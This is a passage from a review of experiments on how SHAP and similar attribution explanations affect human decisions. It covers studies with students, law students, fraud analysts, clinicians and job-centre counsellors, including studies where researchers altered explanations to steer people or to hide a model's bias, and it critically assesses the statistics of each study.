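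Students did worse on the six puzzles with bad explanations than on the seven with good ones (p < 0.001). If one student's accuracy were drawn at random from each set, the score with good explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. Their confidence was not reliably lower (p = 0.086), which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading.

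With only 22 students, the test could easily have missed a real drop in confidence. A bigger problem is that each puzzle came with only one kind of explanation, so the six puzzles with bad explanations may just have been harder. Swapping the explanations between puzzles for half the students would have settled this.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) examines the same problem using a clinical task in which the researchers graded the explanations for correctness. With saliency maps, which are heatmaps over an image, people's accuracy fell by 4.9% when a comparatively good explanation accompanied wrong advice or a comparatively poor one accompanied right advice. Written explanations were riskier, because people were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively correct written explanation than when it came with no explanation.

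A more correct explanation helps when the model is right, but it can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. To catch the model's mistakes, a decision-maker needs the explanation to look worse when the model is wrong, and measuring the explanation's correctness doesn't test for that.

### Scores altered to steer people

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered attribution scores to push people towards chosen decisions, whereas the errors described so far were not aimed at any particular decision. They compared the results with those from ordinary SHAP and LIME scores.

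They used four tasks: predicting income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. They first recorded how 272 people responded to different scores and trained a model to predict those responses. They then used the model to produce altered scores that still supported the AI's actual prediction overall. Finally, they tested the scores on nearly 1,200 more people, each of whom judged 15 cases with only one kind of score.

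One set of alterations aimed to make decisions unfair, for example by pushing people to expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. Li and Yin measured fairness by the gaps between groups in false alarms and in missed cases. For false alarms, they took the defendants who did not reoffend and compared the share of Black and white defendants whom participants had expected to reoffend. Missed cases included defendants who reoffended although participants had expected them not to. Another set of alterations aimed to help people by steering them towards the answer favoured by a combination of human and AI judgement.

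| Task | AI accuracy | Effect of unfair alterations, compared with SHAP and LIME | Effect of helpful alterations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | Larger gap in false alarms (p < 0.05) | Higher |
| Reoffending | 62% | Larger gap in false alarms (p < 0.05) | Higher |
| Biased text | 79% | Larger gap in missed cases (p < 0.01) | Higher |
| Toxic text | 86% | Larger gap in false alarms, weaker evidence (p < 0.1) | No reliable difference |

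All the groups working on a task saw the same predictions, so these differences must come from the scores. This is the strongest evidence that people respond to the content of attribution scores and not just to the presence of a chart. The result is consistent with Dinu and colleagues' placebo experiment, in which random bars often did about as well as real explanations. Random errors push people in different directions and can cancel out, while Li and Yin's alterations all pushed the same way.

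Participants rated the altered scores about as highly as SHAP and LIME scores for transparency, usefulness and trust, whether the alterations were harmful or helpful. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. However, their survey only collected ratings and had no question about whether anything looked wrong. Each participant also saw only one kind of score, so had nothing to compare it with. The finding is still worrying in practice, because a loan officer or a judge would normally see only one kind of score too.

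Li and Yin also altered scores to help people make better decisions. They did this without looking inside the AI model, and had no reason to expect the altered scores to describe it better than SHAP does. Yet people made more accurate decisions with them in three of the four tasks. An explanation can therefore be less faithful to the model but more useful to the person. However, users can't tell whether someone has altered the scores to help them or to steer them.

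The experiment shows that altered scores can make decisions less fair than SHAP scores do. Because it had no prediction-only control, it does not show whether ordinary SHAP scores make decisions fairer or less fair than no explanation.

### Hiding a model's bias

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied how people decide whether to use a model at all. Their participants were law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which features a bail model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the list of features to exclude, while past time in jail and past failures to appear in court topped the list to include.

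The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They asked 41 of the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, showing each student either the model itself or one of three explanations of it.

| What students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
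| An explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| An explanation with the two wanted features but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the gap between 70% and 88% means little, but the gap between about 10% and 70% is much harder to explain by chance. The students' written reasons suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender. They trusted the model when they didn't see either, although the instructions warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

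All three explanations reproduced the model's decisions in at least 97% of cases, which was possible because other features in the data carry much of the same information as race and gender. All three would therefore have passed a check on whether an explanation predicts the model's output, including the two that left out what the students most wanted to know. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people ask for different explanations of the same model as a safeguard. When six more students could do so, only one trusted the model, but six people are too few to show that this works.

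Padding an explanation may have a similar effect to leaving things out of it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), 83 people judged whether candidates would pass the bar exam. Some saw only a basic explanation. Others also saw extra material, which in the fullest version included charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. As the title states, the extra material led to unjustified support for the model.

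### Are invented errors like real ones?

Of the experiments above, only Li and Yin's showed people real SHAP scores, and it used them only as a comparison for the altered ones. The heatmaps resemble SHAP charts because both show which parts of the input mattered. But a SHAP chart also shows the direction and size of each contribution, so it can mislead in ways a heatmap can't. The explanations from SAL3 and the chatbot were written arguments, and those in the bail study were lists of rules for the whole model.

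The results for written explanations may not carry over fully to bar charts. In *Fool Me Once?*, people who received wrong advice were 6.2% less accurate with written explanations than with saliency maps. The bail result depends less on the format, because the students reacted to which features they could see. Someone can hide a feature in a SHAP chart too, for example by grouping ages into bands until age ranks lower. A chart without race near the top would probably reassure people similarly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani did not test one.

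A more basic objection is that researchers invent errors larger or neater than those SHAP makes in practice. Li and Yin searched for scores that would change people's minds, and Lakkaraju and Bastani designed explanations to hide exactly what the students objected to. Such results are closer to a worst case than to typical use at a bank.

But SHAP's own errors can be about as large as invented ones. In the tiny models that Huang and Marques-Silva studied, the decisive feature sometimes gets an exact SHAP score of zero. No one knows how often this happens in models that people use at work.

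Some instability in practice is less serious than it sounds. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data, the SHAP ranking of "worst perimeter" and "worst area" flipped 48% of the time. Three other pairs of features flipped 28% to 42% of the time. However, the features in each pair had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, so a doctor who looked at area instead of perimeter would probably reach the same conclusion. Each ranking was also faithful to its own model. The flips matter more to a scientist who wants to name the key predictor of a disease than to a doctor assessing one patient.

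The invented errors in these experiments are neater than real ones, so the results could overstate or understate how much real errors mislead people. Li and Yin's alterations pushed every participant in the same direction, while SHAP's ordinary errors have no target and may partly cancel out over many decisions. Individual decisions can still go wrong, and the errors don't cancel out this way when one choice, such as a badly chosen baseline, distorts the scores in every case. In the heatmap experiment, the researchers moved a single block sideways. Real attributions are often scattered and noisy, which might make their errors easier or harder to notice.

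People can miss large errors in real SHAP output. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) planted faults in California housing data and asked 21 people, two thirds of them computer science students, to check whether a model worked as intended. One fault swapped the labels of longitude and the number of households, so latitude appeared very important while longitude appeared hardly to matter. Only two people found any of the planted faults with SHAP, and only one did with LIME. Even so, participants generally rated their understanding and their confidence in the model highly.

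Weber's experiment had no group without explanations, and its participants were few and mostly inexperienced. But the result agrees with the earlier experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists missed most of the planted problems, so even large errors are evidently easy to miss.

Because of this objection, these experiments can't be used to estimate how much harm SHAP does. They still show that people's decisions can follow altered scores without their ratings showing any suspicion. To measure the harm from SHAP's own errors, researchers could take a model small enough to analyse completely, then show one group its SHAP scores and another the corrected scores that Létoffé and colleagues propose. None of the experiments above made that comparison. In the closest existing work, such as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study of fraud analysts, people see several real versions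 of the Shapley score for the same predictions.

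## Experiments with fraud analysts and clinicians

Researchers have tested attribution scores with fraud analysts and doctors. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, these professionals may know facts about a case that the model wasn't given, and may have learned from years of practice when to distrust a computer. The fraud experiments are easier to compare with each other because three teams with overlapping members have run them on similar tasks since 2021.

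### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model approves payments with low risk scores and declines those with high ones, and analysts review the rest. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 of these payments, about half of them fraudulent. They began with only the payment details, then reviewed other payments with the model's score. In the last stage they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they raised the risk score and green if they lowered it.

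| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

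With the score alone, the analysts did barely better than chance. Jesus and colleagues suspect that the score helped little because they had picked payments the model was unsure about. They count the 11-point drop as significant (p = 0.08), but only because they used a lenient threshold. SHAP seems to have recovered most of the loss, but that 8.7-point gain was not significant. A simple 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 18 points, and even this is too narrow because only three people made all the decisions.

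The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences. Half the payments in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than in the analysts' normal work. With the score alone, they approved about 78% of the payments, which makes sense when fraud is rare but here meant approving many fraudulent ones.

### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

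Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer, using payments new to each analyst. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can. Each condition had 500 payments. In one placebo condition, the explanation listed randomly chosen features. In a second, it listed plainly irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

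The researchers also stopped using accuracy as the main measure, because missing a fraud costs this retailer much more than blocking a genuine customer. They measured lost revenue instead. With their estimates of the costs, the formula comes to

$$\text{lost revenue}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,M}{4\,L}$$

*B* is the total value of the legitimate payments that the analysts blocked, *M* is the total value of the frauds they let through, and *L* is the total value of all legitimate payments. Letting through a $100 fraud costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the bank's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs $80, assuming that half of these customers pay another way and nine in ten keep coming back. The 4 stands for the sale itself plus three times its value in future sales.

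| What the analysts saw | Lost revenue | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| … and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| … and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
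| … and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| … and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per decision and raised their accuracy by 5.6 points, mainly because they blocked fewer legitimate payments. Lost revenue hardly changed, since blocking a legitimate payment costs little. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have let every fraud through.

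Adding SHAP to the score made no significant difference to accuracy, frauds caught or lost revenue. By a simple calculation, it could still have raised or lowered accuracy by about five points. Decisions took 16 seconds longer with SHAP (p = 0.01), but some of this delay comes from the ten minutes the researchers added for each escalated payment. Five more escalations in 500 would account for about 6 of the 16 seconds. SHAP was also the first explanation the analysts saw, and they may have needed time to get used to it.

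The analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone and 38.4% with SHAP. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 5. The analysts also caught just as few frauds with random features on the screen, so if the fall is real, the content of the SHAP scores probably didn't cause it. A possible cause is that the explanations came last, when the analysts may have been less watchful.

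The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they had only the score. This rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, but the rise with SHAP was not significant. They were less confident with the placebo explanations than with the real ones, so they could evidently tell that something was wrong. Yet they didn't escalate more payments or decide differently with the placebos.

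Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment. The results did differ for the score, which seemed to harm accuracy in 2021 and improved it in the repeat, but they differed less for the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier team found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. So neither experiment established that SHAP helps, and the apparent benefit in the first disappeared in the second.

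In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had pointed them to parts of the payment record worth checking. They wanted more context, such as whether the highlighted features agreed with their own past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so they wouldn't have to read the whole record. The scores may therefore be more useful for deciding what to show an analyst than as an additional chart.

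### Eight versions of the Shapley score

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function, the rule for filling in missing features, matters to the people who read the scores. They recruited 37 participants, almost half of whom rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. Only five were professional fraud analysts, too few to show whether professionals respond to explanations differently.

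The participants completed 3,735 case reviews from five datasets, which covered real card payments, maternal health, personal credit, home-equity loans and income. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM model (a widely used tree method) on each dataset. The screen layout was the same for every case, except that some cases omitted the explanation, a bar chart of the four largest scores. After each decision, participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing.

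Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise those odds to 4.5, or being right 82% of the time, and an odds ratio of 1 means no change. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. The estimates account for the dataset, the model, the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

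| Value function | What replaces the missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Random values, all equally likely within a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | Values from real records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values from real records, with each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
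| Conditional | Values from records that resemble the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from records whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss. For a reviewer who would be right 70% of the time without an explanation, the lowest odds ratio, 0.76 for the marginal version, corresponds to 64% accuracy, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 72%. The highest, 1.19 for the joint-marginal version, corresponds to 74%, with an interval of about 66% to 80%.

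No version of the explanations reliably sped up decisions either. The zero-baseline version slowed the typical decision by about 16%, and the uniform version slowed it by about 11%.

### Did confidence rise without good reason?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight estimated odds ratios are above 1, but the increase is clear only for the mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions. If a reviewer would otherwise rate her confidence as strong in 40% of cases, the conditional version's odds ratio of 1.58 would raise this to about 51%. The filtered conditional version's 95% interval, from about 1.02 to 1.65, barely excludes 1, which is weak evidence given that the researchers made eight comparisons.

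The interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.42 for the marginal version, which is the closest to what the SHAP software computes when the user supplies a background dataset. Amarasinghe and colleagues also found no significant rise in confidence with SHAP, so the fraud experiments provide little evidence that the standard scores make reviewers overconfident. The evidence is stronger for some of the alternatives.

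It is also unclear whether the value functions themselves caused the rise in confidence. To produce scores quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate a slower calculation. For six of the versions, the network's top feature matched the slower calculation's in 80% to 90% of cases, but the match rate was only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. These two versions raised confidence most, so participants may have been reacting partly to approximation errors.

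Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that confidence rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and concluded from this that explanations create a severe risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily. But a person can feel surer of a decision without following the model more often. They don't report how often people followed wrong predictions with and without an explanation, which is the comparison needed to measure automation bias.

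The reported odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's score got further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). People may have followed the model when it was wrong, or the cases that were hard for the model may also have been hard for people. The odds ratio combines cases with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made the drop steeper. The review logs record the model's prediction, the explanation and the decision, so it should be possible to test this directly.

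Researchers could also use the logs to check whether people became more confident only when they were right. If so, the extra confidence would be useful even though average accuracy stayed the same, because a manager could send low-confidence cases to someone else.

### Clear explanations and good test results

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, although it fills in each missing feature separately and so combines real values in the least realistic ways. They found the zero-baseline, uniform and filtered conditional versions more confusing than average. The joint-marginal version had no clear effect on participants' confidence, while the filtered conditional version may have raised it slightly even though they found it confusing.

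Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether computed measures of quality predict what people find clear. A deletion test removes features in order of their scores and records how quickly the model becomes unsure. An insertion test puts the features back and records how quickly the model becomes sure again. *Sparsity* measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. It is the sum of the scores' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal scores give 2, and a single non-zero score gives 1, the most concentrated result possible.

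The zero baseline did best on the deletion test but had the worst clarity ratings. The filtered conditional version did best on insertion and sparsity, but participants also found it confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and the researchers report that participants were less confident with sparser explanations. One possible reason is that the measures cover all the features (up to 54), while participants saw only the top four. A developer who used these measures to choose a version for analysts could easily have chosen one that analysts find confusing.

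### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Some cases included recommendations that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, but the researchers had chosen these themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and each clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

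Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. With advice, their average depended on whether it was right and on the explanation:

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a note that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

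Wrong advice with a feature-based explanation did significantly worse than no advice (p = 0.004), and it was the only condition in the table that did. However, it scored only 0.036 below wrong advice alone (0.298), and a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice leads to worse prescriptions, but not that feature-based explanations add to the harm. The explanations were also simulated rather than generated by SHAP.

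The clinicians' confidence stayed about the same in every condition. Many also ignored good advice. Someone who always took the recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 both with and without recommendations. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they weren't familiar with it at all.

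*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) tested whether physicians use explanations to spot bad advice. Physicians examined a mannequin and the records of six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They looked significantly more at the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, but not appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation. Apparently, they noticed a problem but did not turn to the explanation to identify it.

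There was no correlation between how useful the physicians said the explanations were and how much they looked at them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that clinicians' ratings of how useful explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

Expertise may offer some protection against persuasive explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. Wrong AI advice lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with an explanation written by a language model. The physicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their judgement.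 Explanations made them no more accurate than the prediction alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better, a useful change that an average confidence rating can't reveal. Because the explanations were written arguments, the size of the effects may not carry over to SHAP.

### Accepting advice and making better decisions

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when the advice came from an AI and included marks on the X-ray. Those who weren't specialists in the task benefited most. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't distinguish physicians who judged it well from those who would have accepted any advice. The marks may have helped physicians see the problem for themselves, or they may equally have made them more willing to agree, in which case they would do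 harm whenever the AI was wrong.

Amarasinghe and colleagues point out a similar problem in a study by Lundberg and colleagues (2018), in which five anaesthesiologists judged the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low during surgery. The anaesthesiologists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone, but the study did not test them with the predictions alone.

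*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three AI displays with the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms. Among patients who did not have strep throat, and so didn't need a confirmatory test, participants recommended one for 51% when they saw the AI's prediction with feature contributions, 45% when they saw it with figures on the AI's general performance, 40% when they saw it with similar cases, and 30% when they used the checklist. The differences among the three AI displays were not significant (p = 0.387), so the extra tests may have more to do with the AI than with the type of explanation.

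### Explanations that doctors approve of

Many medical studies measure only doctors' opinions of the explanations, which are usually favourable. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* found that attribution scores and two other kinds of explanation all raised clinicians' trust in a model and their sense of understanding it.

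Interviews suggest that this approval comes partly from explanations agreeing with what clinicians already believe. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff liked SHAP charts for their colours and quick overview, and many said that the scores matched their experience. One clinician was pleased to see a blood marker of heart strain at the top, because "that matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. If doctors approve of an explanation because it agrees with their beliefs, their approval is weak evidence that the explanation describes the model correctly.

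He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built agreement with medical knowledge into the scores they used to explain a neural network that recommends insulin doses. They started with the Shapley–Taylor index, an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of features. Three specialists then reviewed the explanations, and the researchers added penalties to the calculation for scores that conflicted with medical knowledge.

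In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. In the original method's explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. The researchers considered this wrong, and in the final version's explanation it raised the dose. Over 40 cases, the overlap between the ten features with the largest scores and those the specialists considered most important rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

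The correction changes the explanation but not the model, so it can hide a real fault. If the network really did lower the dose as blood sugar rose, the original score was right and the correction concealed a dangerous error. If the original score was only a sampling error, the correction made the explanation more accurate. The explanation's agreement with specialists can't show which of these happened.

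He and colleagues then tested the final explanations on eight clinicians. Each went through the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. They first chose doses alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. A panel of specialists set the reference doses.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Doses close to the panel's | Confidence (1–10) |
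|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | not stated | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 81.9% | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 84.8% | 8.49 |

The researchers emphasise that junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with the explained system, but this comparison is with no AI at all. For the whole group, the gain from adding the explanation to the AI's dose was not significant, while average confidence rose by 0.7 points. All the clinicians saw the explanation on their third pass through the same patients, so familiarity with the cases may explain part of both changes.

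In a further test with ten cases, He and colleagues created faulty explanations by shuffling the scores among the features, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and became a loss for some clinicians, especially junior ones. Because the researchers measured benefit by combining dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, the result doesn't show whether the doses got worse or the clinicians just became less sure of them. Losing confidence would be a sensible reaction to an explanation that makes no medical sense.

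## Field trials in working organisations

The fraud analysts and doctors in the previous section took part in exercises that researchers had set up. In a field trial, people use the scores in their ordinary work, and their decisions affect real clients. Evidence from field trials is scarce even where SHAP is common. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a review of models for patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that explained their models, most often with SHAP. Few linked the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

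The most direct field test of SHAP ran in a European public employment service from October 2019 to June 2020. The researchers reported that SHAP affected counsellors' confidence and made some of their decisions worse.

### A trial in six job centres

People in Portugal who lose their jobs have to register with the country's employment agency to receive financial support. A counsellor then rates each person's risk of long-term unemployment (at least a year out of work involuntarily) as low, medium or high. According to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), counsellors then assign people to retraining, CV help or job-search training, so a wrong rating could direct help to the wrong people.

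The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and 6 about the job centre. Counsellors saw the model's rating and the probability behind it, then kept or replaced the rating and scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three centres, 77 counsellors used this version. At three others, 79 counsellors used a version that also listed the six features with the largest SHAP scores.

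The list showed the six features that had raised the risk most for a high rating, the six that had lowered it most for a low rating, and three of each for a medium rating. A counsellor who saw a high rating was therefore shown no reasons against it, although a standard SHAP chart would normally include some. The trial can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of this one-sided display.

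The service's rules also required counsellors in both groups to look at an older model's assessment. Nobody told them afterwards whether their ratings were right.

### Confidence and familiar features

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) tested for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. They expected counsellors to feel more confident when the SHAP list contained features they already thought important.

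The researchers inferred these beliefs from the counsellors' own ratings. They used a lasso regression, which predicts an outcome from many features but sets most of their weights to zero, and increased its penalty until only seven features remained. These were age, being 36 to 45, being over 56, receiving a social integration subsidy, having had a subsidy suspended, having left a job because the contract ended, and having previously been long-term unemployed. For each jobseeker, the researchers counted how many of the seven were among the six features with the largest SHAP scores.

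Counsellors in the centres without SHAP never saw the list, but the researchers could work out what it would have contained. They used this to make a *difference-in-differences* comparison. They measured how much confidence changed between cases with few matches and cases with many in each group of centres, then subtracted one group's change from the other's. If cases with many matches are easier to judge, that should affect both groups equally and cancel out.

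The paper's regression results imply these averages:

| Matching features | Confidence without SHAP | Confidence with SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Up to one | 3.75 | 3.71 | −0.04 |
| Up to two | 3.73 | 3.74 | +0.01 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

Comparing cases with four or more matches to cases with none gives 0.03 + 0.25, or 0.284 with unrounded numbers. The figure falls to 0.078 when the comparison group includes cases with one match, and to 0.028 when it includes cases with up to two matches.

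Most of the 0.284 comes from counsellors who felt less sure when the list contained nothing they considered important. When the list contained four or more features they considered important, counsellors were barely more confident than those who saw no list. The table seems to show doubt about unfamiliar explanations more than the unwarranted confidence that Wan and colleagues describe as the danger.

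Cases with no matches were also rare. Judging by the standard errors, they made up about 4% of the cases with up to two matches in the centres without SHAP. For the great majority of jobseekers, SHAP hardly changed counsellors' confidence.

Wan and colleagues worry that a counsellor who is surer about one of two equally risky jobseekers will give that person more help. They did not test whether this happened. The 2022 paper also did not compare confidence with accuracy, so it can't show that confidence was unearned.

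### A feature that counsellors disagreed with

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, checked the ratings against jobseekers' actual outcomes, which they collected in December 2021. They also looked for a feature on which counsellors and the model disagreed. Using data from the centres without SHAP, they ran one regression to find which features were associated with a high-risk prediction, and another to find which were associated with counsellors raising or lowering the model's rating. They identified college education as the point of conflict. The model tended to rate graduates as higher risk, and counsellors tended to lower those ratings.

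The accuracy analysis covers the 5,728 cases that the model rated high risk. Keeping the high rating counted as correct if the person became long-term unemployed, and lowering it to medium or low counted as correct if the person did not.

The SHAP centres were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the others when college education was not on the list, and 13.9 points less accurate when it was on the list or, in the centres without SHAP, would have been. The difference of 10.4 points is the estimated harm from displaying the feature, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 16.3 points based on the paper's standard error. These figures adjust for the model's probability and the quarter in which the person registered.

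A further analysis separated ratings that counsellors kept from those they changed. The paper's coefficients imply the following differences between the centres with SHAP and those without:

| College education on the list? | Counsellor's choice | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kept the high rating | −2.4 points | −0.01 |
| No | Lowered it | +2.3 points | +0.10 |
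| Yes | Kept the high rating | −7.3 points | +0.17 |
| Yes | Lowered it | −19.2 points | −0.06 |

The largest loss occurred when counsellors overruled the model on cases with college education on the list. Without SHAP, they were fairly good at choosing which of these ratings to lower. A lowered rating was only 16 points less likely to be right than one they kept, compared with 43 points in other cases. With SHAP, the gap in the college-education cases grew to about 27 points.

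Wan and colleagues attribute the harm to counsellors giving too much weight to a displayed feature that clashes with their beliefs and paying less attention to the rest of the case. A counsellor might see "college education" listed as a reason for high risk, find this absurd and lower the rating, without considering that the person is 58 and has been out of work for months. The large loss among overruled predictions fits this explanation.

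The researchers did not measure attention, though, and the table compares groups that the counsellors created by choosing which ratings to lower after seeing the SHAP list. The lowered ratings in the two groups of centres may therefore concern different kinds of people. The investment game by Bauer and colleagues offers some laboratory support, because people who saw charts also overruled the model more often on a trait they already had views about. But in that game the chart agreed with their views.

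The confidence results do not fit confirmation bias well. When college education was on the list and counsellors kept the high rating, they were more confident than those without SHAP, even though the list included a reason they had supposedly rejected. Counsellors may feel more confident when the list contains features they consider relevant, regardless of the direction of the scores. The 2022 analysis can't rule this out, because its measure of overlap counts shared features whether or not counsellors and SHAP agree on their direction.

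### What did the counsellors believe?

Both papers depend on inferring counsellors' beliefs from ratings they gave after seeing the model's output. In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the final ratings mix human and algorithmic judgement, but treat them as close to human judgement. That assumption is generous, because five of the seven features used to infer counsellors' beliefs also appear in the 2024 paper's list of the nine features that best predict the model's output. A "match" may therefore partly mean that the SHAP list contained the features the model usually relies on.

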